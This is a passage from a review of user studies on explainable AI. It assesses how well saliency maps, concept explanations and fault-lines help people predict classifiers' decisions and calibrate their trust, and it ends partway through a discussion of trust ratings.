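Akula and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other classifiers. ResNet-50 is a deeper network than VGG-16, and PACNet adjusts its filters to the content of each image. The groups were even smaller, each with 4 non-experts or 2 experts.

| Explanation | ResNet-50, non-experts | ResNet-50, experts | PACNet, non-experts | PACNet, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
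| Grad-CAM | 21.6% | 20.1% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| LIME | 26.9% | 25.4% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| CVE | 38.1% | 43.1% | 41.5% | 39.1% |
| TCAV | 42.2% | 46.0% | 40.1% | 38.6% |
| Fault-lines alone | 54.2% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 57.0% |
| CX-ToM | 58.3% | 56.0% | 54.8% | 59.8% |

The order is much the same as with VGG-16, which gives some support to the advantage of fault-lines. Small differences mean little, though, because if the researchers again used eight test images, one answer from one of two experts would change the group's score by 6.25 points. CX-ToM beat fault-lines alone in all four columns, but by only 1.0 to 4.1 points, or about one answer at most. The researchers describe Grad-CAM's improvement in trust as smaller with PACNet, but the repeats had no group without explanations, so they can't show whether Grad-CAM improved the score at all.

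In another small experiment, people judged whether ResNet-50 or AlexNet, an older and less accurate classifier, was more reliable. Each group of four saw both classifiers' labels and explanations, but only for images that both had labelled correctly, so people had to judge from the explanations and not from visible mistakes. The CX-ToM group picked ResNet-50 with an average confidence of 7.7 on a scale from 0 to 9. The TCAV, CEM and Grad-CAM groups also picked it, but with average confidence between 2.6 and 4.9, and the remaining groups did not. This task is closer to a practical decision about which model to trust, but four people per group is too few to rank the explanations.

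The last study in the series, *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022), tested only existing explanation methods. Akula and Zhu assigned 180 people from the psychology subject pool to nine groups and used VGG-16 to classify photographs of birds. They use "attention" to mean maps of the important parts of an image, not the attention weights inside a language model. Five groups saw these maps, made with CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, LRP or SmoothGrad. Three groups saw explanations from TCAV, CEM or CVE, and one saw no explanations.

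Akula and Zhu report that JPT, JNT and Rc scores with the five maps did not differ significantly from those with no explanation, while scores with TCAV and CVE were significantly higher than with the maps. Their groups were larger than those in the earlier classifier experiments, with about 20 people each if the groups were equal, and they again scored JPT and JNT separately. But they give no values for any of the three measures, so readers cannot tell how large the differences were or whether an explanation helped people more with the model's successes or its failures.

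Their conclusion about maps is also broader than the earlier results support. In *CX-ToM*, non-experts who saw LIME explanations scored 46.1%, more than double the no-explanation score and less than four points below TCAV. Ratings of the explanations changed even more between the two studies. Non-experts in *CX-ToM* rated the usefulness of TCAV at 3.2 out of 9 and CAM at 3.6, but in the bird study the ratings were 7.4 and 1.5. The different images may explain some of this change, since concepts such as wing colour may be especially helpful for telling birds apart, but Akula and Zhu do not discuss it.

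## Do explanations help people predict models in other researchers' tests?

Most other research groups that ran prediction tests found smaller benefits than the UCLA group did. Explanations helped people predict the model's decisions in some tasks but not others, and sometimes helped only some participants.

### Correct and incorrect explanations

An explanation can fail because it misdescribes the model or because people cannot use it. Baer and colleagues separated these causes by controlling how correct their explanations were. Each chart showed a randomly wandering line with either an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B). The line had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not easily tell which one determined the class. The explanation was a heatmap that highlighted the stretch of the line that the AI's decision was based on. Participants still had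 to work out what in that stretch mattered.

One group saw heatmaps in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the heatmaps sideways so that they overlapped the right stretch by only 85%, 70% or 55%. Someone guessing would score 50%. The last column of the table shows how many people could describe the AI's rule afterwards.

| Correctness of the explanation | Participants | Average score | Standard deviation | Described the rule |
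|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Scores at 70% and 55% were significantly lower than at 100%. Scores did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Most of the drop therefore occurs between 100% and 70%, but the experiment can't show where in that range.

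The averages don't show how unevenly participants learned. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 people correctly predicted the AI's decision on at least 16 of the 20 test charts, which someone guessing would do less than 1% of the time. Many of the others stayed near 50%. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%, and scores were only slightly more spread out than guessing would produce. Less correct explanations reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

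Of the 23 high scorers, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 described something else and 2 reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without forming an accurate idea of the rule, or they may have struggled to put the rule into words. Self-reported understanding fell less sharply than the scores. In the group with fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% and 37% in the two groups that predicted little better than chance.

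Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a misplaced heatmap is worse than no explanation. The simulated AI was always right, so participants never had to predict a mistake.

### What a fair test needs

Hase and Bansal designed their experiment in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to isolate the effect of explanations. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The forward simulation test had four phases. Participants first studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's output, and then predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations. Finally, they predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The measured effect of an explanation was the change in accuracy between the two rounds of predictions.

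The first round provides a baseline, since people can predict many of a model's decisions without explanations. Before seeing any explanations, participants correctly predicted an average of 62.7% of the model's decisions on the film reviews and 70.7% on the income records. A researcher who tested people only after showing them explanations could credit the explanations with what people had learned from the examples or already knew.

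Hase and Bansal withheld explanations during the forward test because the explanations could give away the answers. In three earlier studies, including the one by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, people saw explanations of the same items they were predicting. The drawback of withholding explanations is that the test also measures memory. Participants could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

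Hase and Bansal balanced the model's right and wrong answers so that people could not predict the model well just by naming the true label. They also required a prediction for every input, because some explanations apply to only a few inputs and would look better than they are if people could skip the rest.

Hase and Bansal's study lacked the remaining control, a comparison group that saw no explanations. They compared each participant with their own earlier score, which removes differences in skill between people but not the effect of practice. In the second round, participants had studied the same examples twice and had already thought about the same test inputs. Suppose their accuracy rose from 60% to 70%, while a group that went through all four phases without explanations rose from 60% to 66%. The explanations would then account for only four of the ten points.

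Colin, Fel and colleagues criticised this fixed order in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022) and assigned different people to each condition instead. They did not test people before training, but random assignment makes the groups similar on average. They also added a group that saw maps of eye-catching regions, made without the model. If those maps had raised scores, the benefit of real explanations might have come simply from people paying closer attention to the images.

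The main CX-ToM experiment met most of these standards, but Akula and colleagues do not report a first test or a balance of right and wrong answers.

### Few clear benefits on text and tables

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME. Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always produces the same output. Prototype shows a known example that resembles the input. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that would change the output, and Composite combines the other four.

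They also ran a counterfactual test, which differed in form from the one Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed. Participants saw an input, its true label, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They then predicted the model's output for the edited version. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original output.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

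| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME on income records (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). If no explanation had any effect, about one in 20 changes would still reach significance by chance, so these two results are weak evidence. In the forward test, which is closest to UCLA's, no explanation had a significant effect and three of the five averages fell.

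The margins of error were between about 8 and 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the explanations. But it would probably have detected a gain as large as the 48-point difference between fault-lines and no explanation in CX-ToM.

### Where saliency maps helped

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 online participants and six methods for making saliency maps. Each of the three tasks had two classes. After each set of five training images, participants predicted the classifier's output for seven new images, shown without explanations. They could look back at the training images, so they had less to remember.

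The researchers measured usefulness with a ratio:

Utility-K = (accuracy after training with explanations) ÷ (accuracy after training without them)

K is the number of training images. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall Utility score combines the values from the three rounds.

In the first task, the classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM maps, which came near the bottom in CX-ToM, were the most useful here. People who trained with them averaged about 82% over the three rounds, compared with 62% for the no-explanation group, for a Utility of 1.34. Two other methods, Occlusion and SmoothGrad, also helped significantly. The maps that did not depend on the model had a Utility of 0.95, so simply seeing a map did not help.

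The second task used leaves from two plant families that non-experts would struggle to tell apart. Three methods helped significantly, with Utility scores of 1.11 to 1.13. In the third task, the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods helped. Their scores ranged from 0.90 to 1.00.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because they show where the important features are but not what they are. A map that highlights snow behind a wolf makes the classifier's rule fairly obvious, but people can't tell from a highlighted ear whether its shape or its width mattered. The researchers estimated how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike. This supports their explanation, but the comparison between tasks rests on only three pairs of classes.

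They also found that more faithful maps, meaning those that better identify the pixels that drive the model's output, were not more useful and may have been less so. Baer and colleagues did find an effect of correctness, but the two studies made different comparisons. The six mapping methods also differ in how their maps look and how complicated they are, and either difference could hide an effect of faithfulness. Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the heatmap, and they used charts on which people could not fall back on their own ability to recognise an object.

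Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a small benefit from maps in an experiment with 64 people. Their classifier detected several kinds of object, and participants had to predict whether it would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar examples, including both successes and failures. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples, but not for the test photographs. Those who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045).

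Participants were much better at predicting the classifier's successes than its failures. They predicted 79.4% of the cases in which it correctly found the animal, but only 46.9% of those in which it reported an animal that was not there and 36.7% of those in which it missed one. The test had equal numbers of both kinds of failure, so these figures give a JPT of 79% and a JNT of 42%. The classifier was right on six of the 14 photographs (43%), but participants expected it to be right 67% of the time.

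The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the two kinds of failure, 49.2% and 43.8%, apparently for the participants who saw maps. If so, the maps raised JNT from about 37% to 46% and left JPT almost unchanged. The researchers caution that they did not design the test to compare types of result. They did not fully balance the order of the photographs, and they included none that the classifier had correctly labeled as having no animal.

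### People expect a model to answer as they would

To explain this excess optimism, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* that people who know little about an AI expect it to make the same decision they would. Most people can easily name the object in a photograph, so they expect the classifier to name it correctly too. When people see a saliency map, they compare it with the explanation they would give for each possible label, and shift their prediction towards the label it fits best.

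The researchers express this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) ÷ Σ p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x)

Here x is the image, e is the saliency map and c is a possible label. P(c | x) is how strongly the person expects that label before seeing the map. p(e | c, x) is how likely the person would be to give that map as a reason for the label. The sum in the denominator runs over all possible labels c′.

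Suppose a person sees a sheep and thinks there is an 80% chance that the classifier will label it "sheep" and a 20% chance that it will label it "goat". The map highlights the horns, which the person would be five times as likely to point to when arguing for "goat" as when arguing for "sheep". Their estimate for "goat" then rises to (5 × 0.2) ÷ (5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8), or about 56%. The map has helped if the classifier did label the animal "goat", but if the classifier relied on the horns and still labeled it "sheep", the map has led the person to expect a mistake that the classifier didn't make.

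To test the theory, the researchers showed people 89 images, of which a ResNet-50 classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each image, participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given, one of which was always correct. Forty-one people saw no explanations, and 46 saw a saliency map with each test image. Other participants marked the regions they considered important for each label, which let the researchers estimate how well each map would fit people's own explanations.

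Without explanations, people expected the classifier to be correct 73% of the time, but it was correct on only 34% of the images. When participants saw the maps, their accuracy across images had a correlation of 0.86 with the theory's predictions. The theory predicted people's answers significantly less well when it used only their initial expectations and left out the comparison of maps.

The maps helped more when the classifier was wrong than when it was right. The table gives the JPT and JNT implied by the researchers' regression, and other scores calculated from those two.

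| | No explanation | Saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| JPT | 86% | 83% |
| JNT | 33% | 47% |
| Sum | 119% | 130% |
| Overall accuracy (Rc) in this test | 51% | 59% |
| Rc if the classifier were right 90% of the time | 81% | 79% |

This is a good reason to report JPT and JNT separately. The sum rises by 11 points, but that doesn't show that the whole gain came from the classifier's failures. The same explanation can even raise or lower overall accuracy, depending on how often the classifier is right. Overall accuracy rose by eight points in this test because two-thirds of the images were failures. With a classifier that is right more than about 82% of the time, it would fall, because the small loss on successes would outweigh the larger gain on failures.

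The three-point fall on correctly classified images could be chance, because there were only 30 such images and the standard error is about four points. The difference between the two effects is better supported. The maps were visible during the test, so the result shows how people interpret a map in front of them, not what they learn from maps and apply to new images.

### Testing explanations without people

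Experiments like these are slow and expensive, so most compare only a few explanations. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues proposed trying explanations first on algorithms that stand in for participants. They call these trials SimEvals (simulated evaluations).

In a SimEval, researchers first build a set of questions that contain the same information a participant would see, such as a person's income record and an explanation, along with the correct answers. They then train a machine-learning model, called an agent, to answer the questions, and test it on new ones. If agents that receive one kind of explanation do much better than agents that receive another, the first kind contains more usable information for the task.

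Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, for which they took the human scores from Hase and Bansal. The second was to say whether increasing one feature would raise the model's output. The third was to detect whether the model's training data contained a particular error, in which an average had replaced some people's ages. For the last two tasks, they ran their own experiments, with 20 people for each kind of information. GAM, in the table, is a type of model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, so those effects can serve as its explanation.

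| Task | Information provided | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Effect of increasing a feature | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Finding an error in the data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
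| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents in the first two tasks had trained on 16 examples. In every task, the explanations that helped the agents most also helped people most, although people scored much lower. Small differences in the agents' scores did not reliably appear in people's scores. In the second task, for example, agents did slightly better with GAM than with SHAP, but people's scores did not differ significantly between the two.

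The comparison for forward simulation has several limitations. The human scores come from income records only and combine Hase and Bansal's forward and counterfactual tests. The agents saw an explanation of each test case, which Hase and Bansal withheld from people in the forward test. Agents with LIME could therefore learn to copy its estimate of the model's output. When agents received only LIME's feature weights, their accuracy after 16 examples fell to 86.3%, slightly below that of agents with Anchor.

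SimEvals are most useful for ruling out explanations that won't help people. If a well-trained agent can't do a task with a certain explanation, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, and testing it on people would waste money. Researchers can also use SimEvals to choose a method's settings or to decide how much to show. In the data-error task, an agent with SHAP explanations of a single case scored 63.2%, but one with explanations of 100 cases scored 99.8%. Chen and colleagues therefore showed their human participants explanations of many cases at once, combined into charts. A high score from an agent is less conclusive, because people may overlook or misread information that an agent can use. Chen and colleagues intend SimEvals to help researchers plan experiments with people, not to replace those experiments.

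Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, built CoXAM, a simulated user meant to reason more like a person. They first listened to 24 students think aloud as they used explanations, and identified seven strategies, such as doing approximate sums or following the branches of a decision tree. CoXAM imitates these strategies and the limits of human memory. It chooses a strategy by weighing how likely the strategy is to give the right answer against how long it takes.

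They then tested 340 people on models that rated wines or classified mushrooms from six attributes. Feature weights helped most with the wines, and decision-tree rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the attributes had less straightforward effects. People also found rules harder to apply from memory than with the rules in front of them, but this was not true of weights. Withholding explanations during the test can therefore put some types of explanation at a disadvantage.

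CoXAM reproduced most of these patterns and matched people's answers better than several standard machine-learning models did. Bin Rawshan and colleagues have so far tested it only on tabular data, with explanations that used weights, rules or a mixture of the two.

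## Does the score rise over repeated sessions?

People who use a model at work may see its answers every day for months, but most prediction tests follow a single session. The UCLA group repeated its test over several sessions in two small follow-up experiments to see whether people would keep improving. Some scores rose, but effective explanations are only one of several reasons people can get better at such a test.

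### Two small experiments

In *X-ToM*, Akula and colleagues suspected that one session was too short for people to understand how the system finds body parts. They gave eight people repeated sessions and, after each one, measured Rc, the share of the system's results that a person predicts. Rc rose for all three of the system's detection processes. The increase became significant after 2.5 sessions for the α process, which detects a body part directly, and after 4.5 sessions for the β and γ processes, which infer a part from smaller or larger ones.

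The researchers measured the score at the end of each session and don't explain how it could improve after 2.5 sessions. The figures may be midpoints, so that 2.5 means the improvement appeared between the second and third sessions, or they may be averages over the eight people.

Inference from context may be harder to understand than direct detection, but the participants probably also saw fewer examples of it, which alone might explain why it took longer. In the 500 test games with online workers, 55.3% of the bubbles illustrated the α process, 23.1% the β and 21.6% the γ. If the eight participants saw a similar mix in every session, they saw more α bubbles in 2.5 sessions than β or γ bubbles in 4.5.

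Akula and colleagues conclude that more sessions would improve people's scores further. But they describe no comparison group for this experiment, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

The follow-up, *CX-ToM*, did compare explanations, with eight non-experts in each group. Every session consisted of a study phase and a prediction test. Justified trust rose fastest in the group that saw CX-ToM's own explanations. It did not rise significantly with CAM or Grad-CAM, the two saliency-map methods that had the lowest scores after a single session. No group improved significantly after the fifth session. The sessions ran back to back, and Akula and colleagues think scores levelled off because it was difficult to concentrate for so long. They left sessions spaced over days or weeks to future work.

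These scores appear only in a chart, and the groups were so small that the lack of a significant rise is weak evidence that scores stayed flat. If each test again had eight images, a group's score in one session came from 64 answers. The difference between two sessions would then have a standard error of about 9 points, and a gain would need to be roughly 20 points to be significant. The researchers could therefore have missed a 10-point improvement in the CAM group, or continued improvement in every group after the fifth session. They also report no test of whether the rises differed between groups.

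### What else could change the score

The table lists six things that could shape a curve like the one in *CX-ToM* and shows whether each would also affect a no-explanation group, whose members see the model's outputs but no explanations.

| Cause | What would happen | Would it affect a no-explanation group? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from explanations | People learn why the model chooses its labels | No |
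| Learning from the model's answers | People notice patterns in the labels, such as two breeds that the model often confuses | Yes |
| Practice at the test | People get used to the questions and the possible answers | Yes |
| Familiarity with the images | People remember the labels of images they have seen before | Yes, if both groups see the same images |
| Fatigue | Scores level off or fall as people lose concentration | Yes, but perhaps less |
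| Ceiling | Scores level off because people cannot predict the remaining labels | Only if its scores get high enough |

Suppose that over five sessions, the score rises from 50% to 70% in a group that sees explanations and from 20% to 35% in a group that doesn't. A single-session experiment would find the initial 30-point gap, which repeated explanations widened by only five points. If the group without explanations had stayed at 20%, the researchers could conclude that seeing the model's answers, practice and familiarity with the images were not enough to cause the other group's rise.

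A no-explanation group is less useful for ruling out fatigue or a ceiling effect. Studying 25 explanations takes more effort than reading 25 labels, so people who see explanations may tire sooner. They may also start with a higher score and so have less room to improve. Either problem could make repeated explanations look less helpful than they are.

The comparison also can't show which of the shared causes raised the no-explanation group's score. Researchers could isolate the effect of practice by having some people take the tests without ever seeing the model's labels. They could also use new images in every session so nobody can recall a label, and leave a day between sessions to reduce fatigue.

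The no-explanation group in *CX-ToM* would have been a suitable comparison, but Akula and colleagues do not describe how its score changed over the sessions. The CAM and Grad-CAM groups offer a partial substitute. If they saw as many labels and took as many tests as the CX-ToM group, any gain from labels and practice alone should have appeared in their scores too. Their scores did not rise significantly, which is some evidence that CX-ToM's explanations mattered, but the evidence is weak because each group had only eight people.

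Fatigue could explain why scores levelled off after the fifth session, but scores could also level off among people who stayed alert, because later sessions may have shown them fewer classes they had not seen before. If each session drew 25 new images at random from the main experiment's 80 classes, a person would on average have seen examples of 27% of the classes after one session, 47% after two, 79% after five and 85% after six. The second session would add about 20 percentage points and the sixth only about 6. The paper does not say whether the sessions used new images.

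### Learning from the model's answers

Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured how much people learn from a model's answers alone, using a model that answers questions about images. Each of the 280 participants worked with a single question, such as what colour the umbrella is, and made predictions for 50 images in a training phase and another 50 in a test. During training, some participants were shown the model's answer, or whether it was right, after each prediction, along with their running score. Nobody received feedback during the test.

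| What people predicted | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model would be right | 62.66% | 75.75% |
| The model's exact answer | 21.27% | 51.11% |

Each participant gave 100 responses, for a total of 28,000, so those without feedback practised as much as those with it. The gains of 13 and 30 points therefore came from the feedback and not from practice.

People learned more than which answers the model gives most often. With feedback, they scored about 20 points higher than they would have by always giving the model's most common answer to their question. For the question about the time, they learned that the model answers with words like "daytime" rather than a clock time, and they noticed which images led to which answer. For the question about how many people are in the image, they realised that the model counts badly and relies on the general look of the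 scene.

Adding explanations to feedback did not significantly improve people's predictions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried attention maps, Grad-CAM maps and a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, which were not named. Explanations also did not help people who had received no feedback and saw explanations only during the test. In pilot runs, the researchers had found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

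The experiment did not rule out a small benefit from explanations, and it did not test fault-lines. But it shows that people can learn a lot from a model's answers in a short time, since the whole task took an average of 10 minutes when they predicted whether the model would succeed and 24 when they predicted its exact answer. In *CX-ToM*, two sessions with 25 new images each would have shown people as many answers as this training phase. They might have learned less from each answer, because they had 80 classes to learn about and did not predict the label before seeing it.

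Longer experience may help further, though the evidence here comes from only two people. An earlier paper on the same tasks, *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), mentions that a researcher who worked on this kind of model predicted its successes and failures with 80% accuracy without feedback, compared with 60% for a researcher in another area of computer vision.

Researchers who want to isolate the effect of explanations can withhold feedback. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants estimated both the true answer and the AI's prediction in 30 trials without feedback. The study compared counterfactual explanations that give a single changed value with ones that give a range. Only those with ranges improved people's understanding of the model significantly over a control group.

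Another design gives every group the same answers and varies only how people receive the explanations. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) did this with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first made predictions about ten people's records. In the learning phase, they studied ten altered records with the model's predictions, and after each one predicted the model's output for a slightly different record. One group received all the explanations in a report, while the other chose questions in a chat window. Finally, both groups predicted the model's output for the original ten records.

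The groups did equally well at the start, and the chat group did better in the final test (p = 0.004), but they did not differ significantly on the tests during the learning phase. Those tests may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since each came immediately after an explanation of a nearly identical record. In a pilot study, the researchers used randomly chosen test cases, and participants struggled to apply what they had just learned. A learning curve therefore depends partly on how closely the test cases resemble the ones people have studied.

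This experiment can show how the two groups compare, but not how much either one improved. The first and last tests used the same records, so familiarity could have raised the final scores. Mindlin and colleagues also marked the first test against people's actual incomes and the last against the model's predictions. They recruited 200 people but analysed only 107, excluding the rest for reasons such as failing attention checks or not finishing.

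### Trust over an hour and over three days

Other researchers have followed trust over time with ratings or decisions instead of prediction tests. In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) asked 15 people to sort parts of an interview transcript into categories with the help of a program that learned from their corrections. They rated their trust in the program repeatedly during the task, which took 60 to 90 minutes. Trust rose and then returned to its starting level when the program gave explanations, and declined when it did not.

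Participants' comments while working suggest why. One person who saw explanations became more trusting as the program seemed to learn, then decided that he had been "a bit optimistic" when it started making mistakes. People without explanations complained that they could not work out how it made its choices. The published curves show only two people from each group, whom the researchers chose for their informative comments and describe as representative. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Holliday and colleagues also don't report how accurate the program was at each point, so the fall in trust after the peak could have been a mistake or a sensible response to worse performance.

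In an experiment reported in *It seems smart but it acts stupid* (2023), people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI, and the AI's accuracy clearly affected their trust. When the AI was accurate, self-reported trust rose over the cases, and trust as measured by behaviour did not decline.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested how much people trust an AI that is usually wrong but explains itself persuasively. They gave 205 people 40 questions in one sitting, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Average trust in the answers fell from 4.9 at the start to 4.5 at the end on a scale from 1 to 7. The fitted decline was smaller, at 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 over all 40. People rated wrong answers about 0.4 points lower than correct ones, but whether one answer was right made almost no difference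 to their rating of the next.

Someone who had worked out that three-quarters of the answers were wrong should have lost far more trust than this. The procedure Fan and colleagues describe does not include telling participants which answers were wrong, so they had to spot the errors themselves. Experience with a model may do little to correct people's trust unless they find out whether its answers were right.

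Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell after people had detected several wrong answers in a row, from 4.1 after one detection to about 2 after ten. But they counted a wrong answer as detected when a person gave it a trust rating of 3 or less. Anyone with ten detections in a row had just given ten low ratings, and would probably give another low one whatever the AI did. So this result is weak evidence that noticing errors lowers trust.

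Each of these experiments took place in a single sitting. *Evaluating the Effect of Time on Trust Calibration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Bernardo and Seva, 2023) spread its experiment over three consecutive days. Each day, 103 people identified the species in 25 photographs with help from an AI that explained its answers. They could accept the AI's answer or enter their own. They also rated how useful the explanation was, how it made them feel and how much they trusted the AI.

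The analysis estimated how strongly these ratings were linked, not whether trust rose or fell. Usefulness became less strongly linked to trust (from 2.43 on the first day to 0.68 on the third) and to accepting the AI's answers (from 2.27 to 1.57). The links between people's emotions and their trust or acceptance did not change significantly. In interviews, participants said they had studied the explanations on the first day to learn the AI's limits, but by the third day most used them as a quick cue. Participants also finished about four minutes faster by then.

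If people in the UCLA sessions lost interest in the explanations in the same way, they would have learned less from later sessions even if they were not tired. Bernardo and Seva's experiment can't confirm this because it had no prediction test and no group without explanations. Its third-day ratings were also running averages that included the first two days, which would have smoothed out sudden changes.

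Akula and colleagues proposed spacing prediction tests over days or weeks, which would show whether people remember what they learned about a model. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) compared types of explanation using people's own ratings of their trust, and still listed repeated exposure as a suggestion for future work.

### When the model changes

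Over weeks or months, the model may change. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied how an update affects people who have already learned when a model fails. Participants played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. If they accepted Marvin's answer, they earned 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could instead have the game work out the correct answer for no reward. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer would earn nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

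Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% for some players. In one group, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. These players earned more than players who got no update. In another group, the update also introduced new errors. These players earned less than players who got no update, even though their Marvin was more accurate, because they had to relearn when to doubt it. Their performance later stabilised.

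A justified trust score would change in a similar way. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 100 objects, all of them blue squares, and a user has learned this pattern perfectly. The user's JPT and JNT are both 100%, for a sum of 200%. If an update fixes five of the blue squares and changes nothing else, JPT falls to 94% and JNT stays at 100%. If the update instead fixes all the blue squares but introduces 15 errors on other objects, the user expects none of the new failures. JNT drops to zero and JPT to 76%, so the sum is well below a guesser's average of 100%. The model's accuracy is 85% after either update. A prediction score therefore applies only to the version of the model that people studied.

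Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score for comparing an old model with its replacement:

C = (cases that both models get right) ÷ (cases that the old model gets right)

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. The researchers trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the old model and 5,000 for the new one. The new models performed better, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the new model got wrong 60% of the cases that the old model had got right. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility, and the first gains came with little loss of performance.

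Users may not notice that their knowledge is out of date. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which people often kept trusting a model after an update had made it worse. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that people will take longer to correct their mental models if they cannot see how an update changed the system's reasoning. New explanations may not be enough to alert them. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) found that changes to a model's explanations after an update did not affect how readily people adopted its recommendations, though they could affect how much people said they trusted the model.

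## Does the score agree with what users say about their trust?

In the two main UCLA experiments, participants rated their trust and took the prediction test. The researchers report that the two measures broadly agree, but they compare only group averages. In other studies, trust ratings and prediction scores sometimes rise and fall together, but not always, and most of these studies also compare groups rather than individuals.

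### The UCLA trust ratings

In *CX-ToM*, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 0 to 9. Akula and colleagues report that the average ratings were consistent with the justified trust scores, with one exception. The CAM, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad groups reported less trust than the group that saw no explanations, even though they correctly predicted more of the classifier's labels. The researchers describe these differences in prediction as not significant.

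*X-ToM* had a similar exception. Akula and colleagues asked participants to rate their "reliance" on the body-part system from 0 to 9, which measured how much they said they relied on it, not whether they followed it. The saliency-map group gave lower ratings than the group that saw only the system's answers, although it predicted the system no worse. Both papers show the ratings only in charts, and neither reports a significance test for the lower ratings.

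A drop in reported trust is not necessarily evidence against the prediction score. Someone who learns that a poor classifier fails on most photographs should predict its decisions better and also report less trust in it. If the maps showed people that the classifier was relying on the wrong part of the image, their lower ratings were reasonable. But people may also have rated the classifier lower because they found the maps confusing. Readers cannot tell these explanations apart without knowing the classifier's accuracy on the test images.

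The agreement in the other groups may also depend heavily on the UCLA researchers' own fault-lines. The trust ratings are not available as numbers, but *CX-ToM* reports how useful participants rated the explanations. Across the eleven non-expert groups that saw explanations, average usefulness has a correlation of 0.78 with the justified trust score. Without the two groups that saw fault-lines, the correlation is only 0.15. Those two groups had by far the highest scores and ratings, which can produce a strong correlation almost by themselves. Usefulness is different from trust, but the correlation between the trust ratings and the score could easily depend on the same two groups.

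### Why group averages are not enough

Even if the group averages for prediction and trust agree perfectly, the people who predict a model well may not be the ones who trust it. Suppose six people study a classifier, three of them with explanations, and then predict its labels for ten images. The three who saw explanations could predict better and report more trust on average, even if the best predictor in each group trusts the classifier least.

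| Person | Explanations | Labels predicted | Trust rating (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
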